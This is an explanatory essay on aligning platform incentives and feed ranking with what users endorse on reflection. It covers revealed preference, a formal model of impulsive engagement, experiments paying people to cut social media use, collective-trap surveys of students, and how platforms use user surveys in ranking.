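# Designing markets that reward what people endorse on reflection

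## What people choose and what they endorse

Most online products earn money from what people do in the moment. A social media company typically sells advertising space between posts and videos, so its income grows with engagement, the industry's term for measured behaviour such as clicks, time spent scrolling and return visits. Many users later regret some of that time, which means their behaviour differed from their endorsed preferences, or what they want on reflection. The company still earns as much from an hour they regret as from a good one.

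Economists, computer scientists and some of the companies have proposed ways to tie income, or the ranking of posts, more closely to endorsed preferences. Some proposals survey users and feed the answers into the ranking software. Others replace advertising with subscriptions, favour posts that political opponents both approve of, subsidise projects that attract many small gifts, or pay a supplier only after a result has arrived. Sellers of AI assistants now face similar choices about what to earn money from. To judge any of these designs, we need to know how people's choices differ from what they endorse, and whether "endorsement" has a definite meaning.

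### Revealed preference

The assumption that what people choose shows what they want is called revealed preference. It began as a proposal about method in 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson suggested that economics "start anew" without the old notion of utility as a quantity of pleasure, which nobody knew how to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the idea as defining preferences in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states. Under this definition, saying that a woman prefers red wine to white means only that she takes the red when she could have had either.

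Later work made this practical. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that if a consumer's choices are consistent in certain ways, some utility function fits them, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists now use these tools to extrapolate from choices they have observed to choices they have not. A ranking system does something similar with clicks, using the videos a user has already watched to estimate which one she is likely to watch next.

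None of this implies that the choices are good for the chooser. In a 1937 paper on how people weigh the present against the future, Samuelson disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare. But *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists frequently assume they can reliably infer preferences from choices, and often go on to count people as well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. They have a decent motive, since an economist who does not defer to people's own choices has to rely on somebody else's idea of what is good for them.

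One reason markets rely on choice is that sellers get paid when buyers buy. Whether buyers are still glad a month later affects sellers only through refunds, reputation and repeat business. Ranking systems rely on choice because data on it is plentiful. A large platform records clicks and viewing times for every user, while satisfaction surveys yield orders of magnitude less data.

### Three gaps

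A choice can fail to show what a person would endorse in at least three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Impulse is one reason people choose things they don't endorse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping, even as he eats, that someone will move the bowl to another table. If the bowl had held salad, the host could much more safely infer that the guest wanted more.

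A product could satisfy every user's considered wishes and still do harm through externalities, which are effects of one person's choice on others that the price leaves out. Suppose a user shares an insulting and false story about a local politician, enjoys the replies, and is still pleased with himself a week later. He endorses his choice on reflection, but it harms the politician and the neighbours who believed the story. Reflection sometimes helps, because people care about others and may care more when they stop to think, but it isn't guaranteed to.

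The remaining gap is between what people believe and what is true. Beck borrows an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her behaviour alone would conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful. Choices reveal preferences only if one knows what the chooser believed. Economists call people naive when they misjudge their future self-control and sophisticated when they foresee it correctly. The same terms can describe how well people judge what a product will do to them. A reader who thinks a news feed keeps her well informed, when it mostly keeps her agitated, makes the same kind of mistake as Sam, though Sam discovers hers within seconds.

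### A model of impulse

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the potato chip example. It covers only the impulse gap, but it shows what goes wrong when a company infers satisfaction from behaviour.

A user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item at hand. System 2 looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the person's real ones. The labels come from psychology, though the paper uses them for convenience and does not lean on the psychological theory. Four quantities describe the situation:

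- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still getting something out of the session.
- W is what system 2 would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has an interest in continuing. The paper calls this the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The paper's word for this is moreishness.

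A session then has two phases. During the first, system 2 is getting value. Since it loses interest with probability 1−q after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v−W. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item comes along that fails to hook system 1. If the last item system 2 wanted already fails to hook it, the user goes at once and the second phase has length zero. On average it lasts p/(1−p) items. Each of these brings no value and costs W, the time that could have gone elsewhere. Adding up the two phases gives:

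Expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. If expected utility is negative it stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Now put in numbers. Let W be 1 and v be 2, so that an item system 2 wants is worth twice the alternative.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
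| Somewhat more moreish | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longer span | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the company runs an A/B test, showing two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they do. One new version raises p from 0 to 5/6. Another leaves p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9. Both double the average session from 5 items to 10, so a company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. But users gain nothing from the product with the first version, and twice as much as before with the second.

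If the company raises p a little further, to 0.85, the wasted part of the session grows to about 5.7 items and expected utility falls to about −0.7. The user stops coming, and session length drops from 10 to 0 in one step. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey", and remark that the person who announces a deleted account is often the one who used it most. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as the user still gains from visiting, making the content more moreish lengthens the session without driving her away, so a company maximising length will continue until the gain is gone.

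The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it can observe session length and not utility. It therefore maximises session length, assuming that longer sessions mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider would be no better placed. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a user's feed for her benefit would also end up promoting whatever engaged her most if it had only her past activity to work from. Replacing the advertisers with a charity would therefore not correct the error.

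Engagement is sometimes a useful guide, because content that appeals to system 1 is often also more enjoyable. The paper has a version in which v rises along with p. If v is 2+p and the other numbers stay at their starting values, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions average 14.5 items. A company following session length would therefore help its users until p reached about 0.55 and harm them after that, and the length data would not show where the change happened. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved, because some content holds people longer only by taking longer to deliver what they came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short one would have done. With p at zero, a q of 0.9 and a v of 1.3, sessions last 10 items and are worth 3, compared with 5 items worth 5 at the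 starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that wherever maximising engagement lowers users' utility, the chosen content is either more moreish than the best content, or longer in span and lower in value. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

Which situation a company is in depends on facts about its content that it has to find out by other means, such as surveys. It can also count visitors, since long sessions among a shrinking group suggest moreish content. If many people leave immediately after a break reminder, p is probably high, because a reminder makes little difference to someone still enjoying herself but lets a hooked user leave. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if turning it on lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is presumably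 more moreish.

The model is theoretical and simple. It assumes that items do not change in character over a session and that users do not form habits, and it leaves out effects on other people. It does not estimate p for any real product, though experiments that paid people to cut down on social media have since measured the self-control problem. Its most important assumption is that System 2 is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly foresees how much time it will lose. Without that assumption, the warning sign disappears. A user whose true p is 0.9 but who believes it is 0.5 expects a visit to be worth 5−1=4, when it is actually worth 5−9=−4. Her sessions last 14 items, longer than any sophisticated user with the same v and q would accept, and she keeps coming back until she learns from experience. Her mistaken belief can therefore hide the impulse gap from both her and the company.

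### What "endorse" can mean

Philosophers and economists have described endorsed preferences in at least two ways. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. On this view, a person endorses a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

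The difference matters for design because Frankfurt's test deals with impulse but not false beliefs: someone can wholeheartedly want to want a useless medicine. Harsanyi's test deals with both, but it appeals to a person who does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of a similar definition that there seems to be no easy way to determine anyone's ideally considered preferences. Neither test addresses externalities, since a calm and well-informed person can still be malicious. Harsanyi dealt with this problem separately by excluding antisocial preferences, such as malice and envy, when adding up the good of society.

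### Whether there is an inner self to consult

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's system 2 preferences are her true preferences, though they acknowledge that one could instead say she has two inconsistent sets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure people's welfare while accepting that their choices are often inconsistent. Economists in this field usually treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this method depicts a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an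 agent exists.

People's choices sometimes depend on something that seems irrelevant. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

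Better reasoning might not settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, every published fact and the self-control of Gandhi, and ask whether the display would still affect him. It might, because knowing precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake need not give him a ranking of the two. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards whichever is at the front. Identifying the rational agent with system 2, the slow, reflective processes, doesn't help either. On the psychologists' own account, these processes evolved later and mostly assist the fast ones when those run into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to have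 a complete set of preferences of their own.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work they had criticized, questioned these criticisms in *On the Econ within* (2016). He described a man who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that we can surely see that health matters more to this man than sweets without positing an agent inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that regret depends on the setting just as choice does. Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry. But if he were in the cafeteria and found he had brought too little money for cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which setting shows his true self doesn't solve the problem, because his answer may also depend on the setting.

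This makes it harder to find endorsed preferences by asking people. Their survey answers also depend on place and mood, and an answer doesn't have more authority just because it comes after the choice.

Two later papers narrow the dispute. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, does without the inner agent. He defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her current ones. A man who intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit and still intends to choose cake has conflicting attitudes, and we can identify the conflict without a theory of what goes on inside him. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also drops the inner agent, but argues that coherence may not yield a single answer. In her example, someone choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute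 and a large, tacky one close to nature might favour the small flat after an annoying journey and the large one after seeing beautiful landscapes on the estate agent's walls. Even if she ought to settle on a ranking, it doesn't follow that she ought to settle on a particular one. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her by her own standards.

A designer's best reply probably starts by conceding this. Thoma notes that her argument doesn't apply to approaches that leave some comparisons undecided. The economists Bernheim and Rangel, for example, respect a person's preference between two things when it stays the same across irrelevant changes of circumstance, and accept ambiguity when it doesn't. This is workable for a designer because she doesn't need a complete ranking of everything a user might do. She needs some cases where the user gives the same answer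 before opening the app, just after closing it and a week later, and still gives it after learning the facts.

Such cases seem to exist. Infante and colleagues allow that a two-part model is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They also accept that a household can fairly be called mistaken if confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for identical electricity. A person who sets a time limit on an app, overrides it and sets it again the next morning looks much like the drug user. Someone who watches cookery videos for longer than she planned and doesn't much mind looks more like Joe with his cake, and the case for intervening there is weak. The objection also leaves the main result about measurement intact, because whether or not system 2 is the real person, session length alone does not distinguish a user who is glad to stay from one who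 keeps trying to leave.

### Four questions for any design

For any market or ranking system meant to reward endorsed preferences, it helps to ask who pays, what measure they pay for, which of the three gaps the design addresses, and how someone could game it. Once a measure earns money, people look for ways to raise it without providing what it was supposed to stand for, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In the model above, session length stands in for the value of the content, but it is easier to raise by making the content moreish than by making it valuable. Measures of reflection can also be gamed. If Joe's answer depends on where he is standing, a company that chooses when and where to ask him can influence what he says.

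An ordinary feed funded by advertising is a baseline. Advertisers pay for attention, which the company measures in views, clicks and minutes. This arrangement addresses the gaps only in that users who feel badly treated eventually leave. Both the company and the people who post on the feed can game the arrangement with autoplay, cliffhangers and provocation.

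## Paying people to use social media less or to switch it off for everyone

Session length does not show how much of a visit a user would have chosen in advance. Economists have tried to measure this by paying people to use an app less or asking what payment they would need to give it up. The smallest payment a person would take is her willingness to accept. This measure is useful for products like Instagram, where price doesn't reveal value because users pay nothing. One experiment used payments to measure the gap between American adults' impulsive and planned use, and a later one used them to measure what students' use of social media costs the people around them.

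### A bonus and a time limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit combined with a self-control problem. Habit means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. This can be harmless, as with practising the piano.

In spring 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that did not reveal what the study was about. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where participants were spending an average of 153 minutes a day.

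They offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus for cutting down over three weeks. It paid $50 for every hour a person cut from her daily average, up to $150, or $2.50 per hour of use avoided. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who had no bonus. After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, which is evidence that use is habit-forming.

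Separately, a randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could loosen it mid-session, although some versions let people postpone a limit once they reached it. The researchers encouraged people to set limits but didn't pay them to. At some point, 89% set limits tight enough to matter, and 78% still had them in the last weeks of the study, after the final survey. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though roughly half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

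This is awkward for revealed preference, because a person who simply wants two hours of Facebook has no reason to pay for something that stops her after one. Most of these people also kept their limits for weeks, through ordinary changes of mood and place, which partly answers the worry that endorsement depends on when and where one asks.

### From a 16% effect to a 31% estimate

In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, is due to self-control problems. That is about twice the reduction that the time limits achieved. The rest of the estimate comes from a two-step model.

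The first step is to estimate temptation in dollars. Since paying $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, it would take about $2.68 an hour to reduce it by a full hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. A charge of about $1.09 an hour (2.68 × 24.3/60) would have had the same effect, so temptation acts like a subsidy of $1.09 for each hour of social media use.

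The second step adds habit. In the model, the speed at which the bonus effect faded implies that an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after. Over all later periods, these after-effects add up to about 0.49 minutes for each minute of steady daily use. If temptation vanished, use would drop by 24.3 minutes at first and then keep falling as the habit weakened. The total fall would be 24.3/(1−0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

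The 48 minutes, or 31%, is a plausible extrapolation from the measured 16%. The model behind it also predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. The estimate could also be too low, because they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although participants often postponed them. Most of their alternative calculations gave larger effects.

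Individuals also differ widely from the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A uniform cap on daily use would therefore restrict many people who have nothing to correct. Voluntary limits are better targeted, since participants who had expressed more interest in cutting down reported benefits two to three times larger than those who had expressed less.

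Most participants seem to have foreseen their own behaviour fairly well. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In the model, this means they underestimated their temptation by a quarter. Their awareness matters because a user who foresaw no temptation would see no point in a time limit.

The harm from overuse looks modest by these measures. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people gave up for the limits. The estimate is small because people still get some value from an hour of unwanted scrolling.

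Giving up a platform entirely has similarly small effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, compared people who left for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports both effects from a later experiment that applied the method to AI, recruiting 625 people and offering the treatment group $80 for complying.

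In the United States, the estimated loss from overusing social media is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. On these figures, social media is a valuable product that many people use somewhat too much. But the estimates of users' gains come from asking each person how much she would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed.

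### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what happens to that value when other people leave too. They surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023, some about TikTok and others about Instagram. Each user faced three decisions about a four-week break:

- how much she would need to be paid to deactivate her account while everyone else carried on;
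- how much she would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate in return for payment;
- whether she would switch off the accounts of all participating students, including her own, and how much money she would give up, or need to receive, for this to happen.

The first two decisions used a standard procedure for getting honest answers, in which a computer draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as the student's minimum, she receives it and has to leave the app; otherwise she keeps her account and gets nothing. She could miss an offer she would have liked by exaggerating her minimum, or have to leave for too little by understating it. In the third decision, a student who preferred a shutdown to receiving $40 with no shutdown counted as willing to pay at least $40 for the shutdown. She did not need to worry about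 her classmates' losses, because the researchers promised to pay each of them enough to make up for the break.

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave the app while others stayed and $39 to leave if other users had been asked to leave too, but they would have paid $24 to have it switched off for everyone. For Instagram, the figures were $47, $37 and $6. Among users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram were willing to pay something for the shutdown. People who didn't use the apps were willing to pay more, and including them raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

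The $55 is the usual measure of consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from a product beyond its price. It compares being on TikTok with being off it while everyone else is on. If being the only one left out is unpleasant, the measure counts avoiding that feeling as a benefit of TikTok, even though TikTok's popularity causes the feeling. Whether students are better off because TikTok exists depends on how the present situation compares with a campus where nobody uses it.

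Counting that campus as zero, the value of being on TikTok with everyone else is −$24. Since leaving alone would cost the average user a further $55, being the only one off it is worth −24−55, or −$79. The second decision shows what the app is worth to someone whose classmates have mostly left. The averages then imply roughly the following values over four weeks:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
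|---|---|---|
| She uses it after most others have left | $39 | $37 |
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

The average student does better by using the app whatever the others do, yet all the students would prefer a campus where nobody used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap. A student with perfect self-control and no false beliefs could still be caught in it.

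The table also suggests that a pact to leave together would be fragile. The average student would still need $39 to stay away after most of her classmates had left, so she would be tempted to return. A pact would be enough if the only problem were that nobody wanted to leave first, because then nobody would want the app back once it was gone. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) suggest that students may enjoy being among the few with access, and conclude that a coordination device alone might not resolve the trap.

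Among users who would rather live without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave the fear of missing out as a reason for staying. In the same group, 33% of TikTok users and 11% of Instagram users mentioned addiction. TikTok use therefore seems to involve a good deal of impulse as well as social pressure.

### How far the student results hold

Students are an unusual group to ask because so much of their social life involves one another. Even among students, only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share of users. The Instagram figure for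 non-users is less reliable because it is based on 25 people.

In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) recruited a much broader sample of 19,923 American users, who valued Facebook at an average of $101 a month and Instagram at $91. They concluded that social media generates significant value. But they asked how much people would need to be paid to leave on their own, so a high figure could reflect enjoyment of the platform, fear of being left out, or both. They also attributed only 8% to 24% of the value to people's direct connections. That might mean social pressure matters less to adults in general than to students, though they did not test how people would feel if everyone left.

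The shutdown's four-week length may matter more. While 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some of them may have wanted a break from the app without wanting it abolished. For Instagram, the difference was reversed, with 46% willing to pay for the shutdown and 57% preferring a world without the platform. The question about a world without each platform was hypothetical, with no money at stake, and it covered the whole world rather than a campus, so the 33% and 57% figures don't establish what students would choose permanently.

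Another problem is that the shutdown never happened. The researchers told students that it would go ahead if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, but they did not recruit that many at any university. At the average college in the sample, only 7% of undergraduates belonged to the survey company's panel. Bursztyn (2025) describes the TikTok scenarios as hypothetical in the study's registry entry, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2024 version that the instructions "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students who doubted that anything would happen could express disapproval of TikTok with little at stake.

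The researchers have a partial answer. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching the threshold at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly. The researchers also ran the same procedure with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students wanted to keep these even when the choice applied to everyone, so the questions do not automatically turn students against a product. But students also valued the navigation apps less when asked about leaving together rather than alone, though the drop was smaller than for Instagram. Something besides fear of missing out probably contributes to the result, perhaps dislike of large technology companies or of other people's phone use.

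The scales also differed, because students could express a negative value only in the third decision, which could have exaggerated the contrast. The researchers checked this by assigning −$210 to everyone who had asked for no payment to leave alone. The average value of staying while others stayed was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. It therefore seems well supported that students lose more by leaving alone than by leaving together. The evidence that the platforms make the average student worse off is weaker, especially for Instagram, where the median user valued the platform's existence at $10.

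Follow-up work in 2026 has extended the idea more than it has tested it. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) compared what TikTok users would switch to under a proposed American ban with what they would switch to if only they left. A ban that politicians have proposed is easier to believe in than a campus shutdown, but the study covers which products people would use instead, not whether they would be glad to see TikTok go. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a related trap, in which people post popular opinions they don't hold and end up worse off than if everyone had been sincere.

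*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) applies the argument to experiments that treat one person at a time. Suppose Alice stops using social media but her friends do not. They still show her posts when they meet, or look at their phones instead of talking to her, and she may feel excluded from plans they make online. The trial would record little or no benefit, even if she would gain a great deal from all of them stopping together. The small effects of individual deactivation are therefore equally compatible with a large collective harm and a small one.

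### What one person can buy

A time limit works because the person harmed by overuse can also prevent it. A company can sell her the tool, or a phone maker can include it, without anyone else's agreement. Yet only 5% of those who took the first survey in the 2020 experiment already used an app to limit their phone use. One explanation is that the experiment exaggerated demand, since its surveys guided people through choosing a limit. Another is that existing tools are too weak. Apple's and Google's built-in limits generally let users override them at once, when the temptation is strongest. Allcott and colleagues suggest a short delay instead, such as a two-minute wait for ten more minutes of Instagram. If temptation fades quickly, the delay will stop most impulsive extensions while still allowing those that users have a good reason to make. They also propose that platforms prompt people to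 set limits, or start them with a default limit that they can change.

No such tool solves the student's problem with TikTok. She can already delete her account for free, but that would take her from −$24 to −$79. She might feel less pressure to keep up if all her classmates used a time limit to scroll less, but setting her own limit doesn't change how much they scroll.

Competition for users can make this worse. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can increase demand by making life less pleasant for people who don't use its product. Its examples are TikTok hiding comments and X blocking full threads from people without accounts. Willingness to accept would also be a poor measure to reward. It reflects the difference between being on the platform and being left out, so a company could raise it by making exclusion more painful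 without benefiting its users.

Remedies for the trap have to change many people's behavior at once. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, which works with retailers and other firms to encourage people to spend time away from social media together. This gives them a commercial interest in the diagnosis, and they acknowledge that it is an open question whether such schemes will spread. An older scheme, Wait Until 8th, asks American parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no family has to go first. More than 145,000 families have joined. Parents may still be tempted to break the promise later, although others can presumably find out fairly easily whether a classmate has a phone.

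Governments can instead ban features that put non-users at a disadvantage, or tax use. In the student sample, a tax heavy enough to end all use would have left people better off on average, but it would have taken the platforms away from the many students who value them. Bursztyn and colleagues think a smaller tax could help by reducing the pressure to join, though those who stayed would have fewer people to interact with. They also point out that platforms might pay users to offset the tax.

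## User surveys as a signal for ranking feeds

Experiments that pay people to leave an app measure the value of the whole product, but a feed has to rank individual posts, and nobody could run such an experiment on each one. Surveys are a cheaper alternative. Several platforms ask a random sample of users about something they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time, and use the answers to rank posts for everyone. The answers are a reflective signal, meaning data intended to capture what people endorse.

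### From a few answers to a ranking score

A platform almost never has a user's own survey answer about a post it is considering showing her. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, displays its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views (Li, He et al., 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A platform therefore trains a model on the answers it does have, along with what it knows about the video, the viewer and her past behaviour, to estimate how any user would rate any post.

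A typical ranking system already predicts whether the user will click, comment or keep watching, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The predicted survey answer becomes one more term in the sum. Suppose a feed has two candidates, a quarrel between celebrities and a guide to changes in the local bus routes. The engagement terms add up to 0.60 for the quarrel and 0.45 for the guide. The predicted chance that the user would call the post worth her time is 0.20 for the quarrel and 0.70 for the guide. The order then depends on the weight given to the survey prediction:

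| Survey weight | Quarrel | Bus guide | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Quarrel |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Quarrel |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Bus guide |

At any weight below 0.3, the company would still show these two posts in the old order, no matter how carefully it surveyed its users.

Real predictions usually separate items less clearly than these do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia. Five of the seven platforms represented already used surveys about individual items. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. When the correlation is this low, a well-calibrated model's estimates stay close to the average. If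 the model predicted 0.40 for the quarrel and 0.50 for the guide, the guide would rank first only if the survey weight exceeded 1.5.

Some platforms have since improved the predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short videos rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model uses the main ranking system's predictions to estimate the chance of a favourable rating. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were correct 48.3% of the time. The new model was correct 63.2% of the time, and it identified 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

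The scarcity of survey answers also causes problems in training, because a single model trained on all the data will learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. Li and colleagues trained a small, separate set of parameters on the survey answers so that the behavioural data could not overwhelm them. They then trained the main model to favour the videos that these parameters rated highly. Kuaishou now uses the system, and the company's satisfaction measures improved in live tests.

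### Who answers, and to what question

Even at these response rates, a large platform collects thousands of answers a day, so the number of answers is less of a concern than who gives them. Meta gives more weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, based on characteristics such as age, region and how much they use the platform, but it can't adjust for characteristics it doesn't record. People scrolling compulsively late at night are presumably less likely to stop for a questionnaire, and their answers would be among the most informative about impulse.

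Random surveys have an advantage over likes and the thumbs-up buttons in AI products, which record only the opinions of people who choose to press them. A small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement on a platform. Organised groups can also flood a post with likes or complaints, but they can't easily get the platform to survey them.

The wording of a survey question affects the answers. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got noticeably different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

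Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by trying questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation.

The timing of a survey also affects what it measures. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is on the screen, once the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues want to capture the immediate experience, which this timing probably does. But a viewer in the middle of a binge answers in the mood that started it, and might answer differently the next morning. These surveys therefore come closer to measuring enjoyment than considered approval.

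### What YouTube and Facebook did

YouTube asks a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and a model predicts how everyone else would rate them. Time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Arab News reported when YouTube first promoted videos this way that the aim was to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing. YouTube's current help page lists two goals for its recommendation system, which are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to satisfy them over the long term. Critics at Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, argue that the company still puts engagement ahead of well-being. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much weight YouTube gives the predicted ratings.

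More is known about Facebook, largely because of leaked documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. This question is unusual because it covers externalities, since users judge a post's effect on other people as well as on themselves. An internal analysis that year found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be rated bad for the world and less likely to be rated good.

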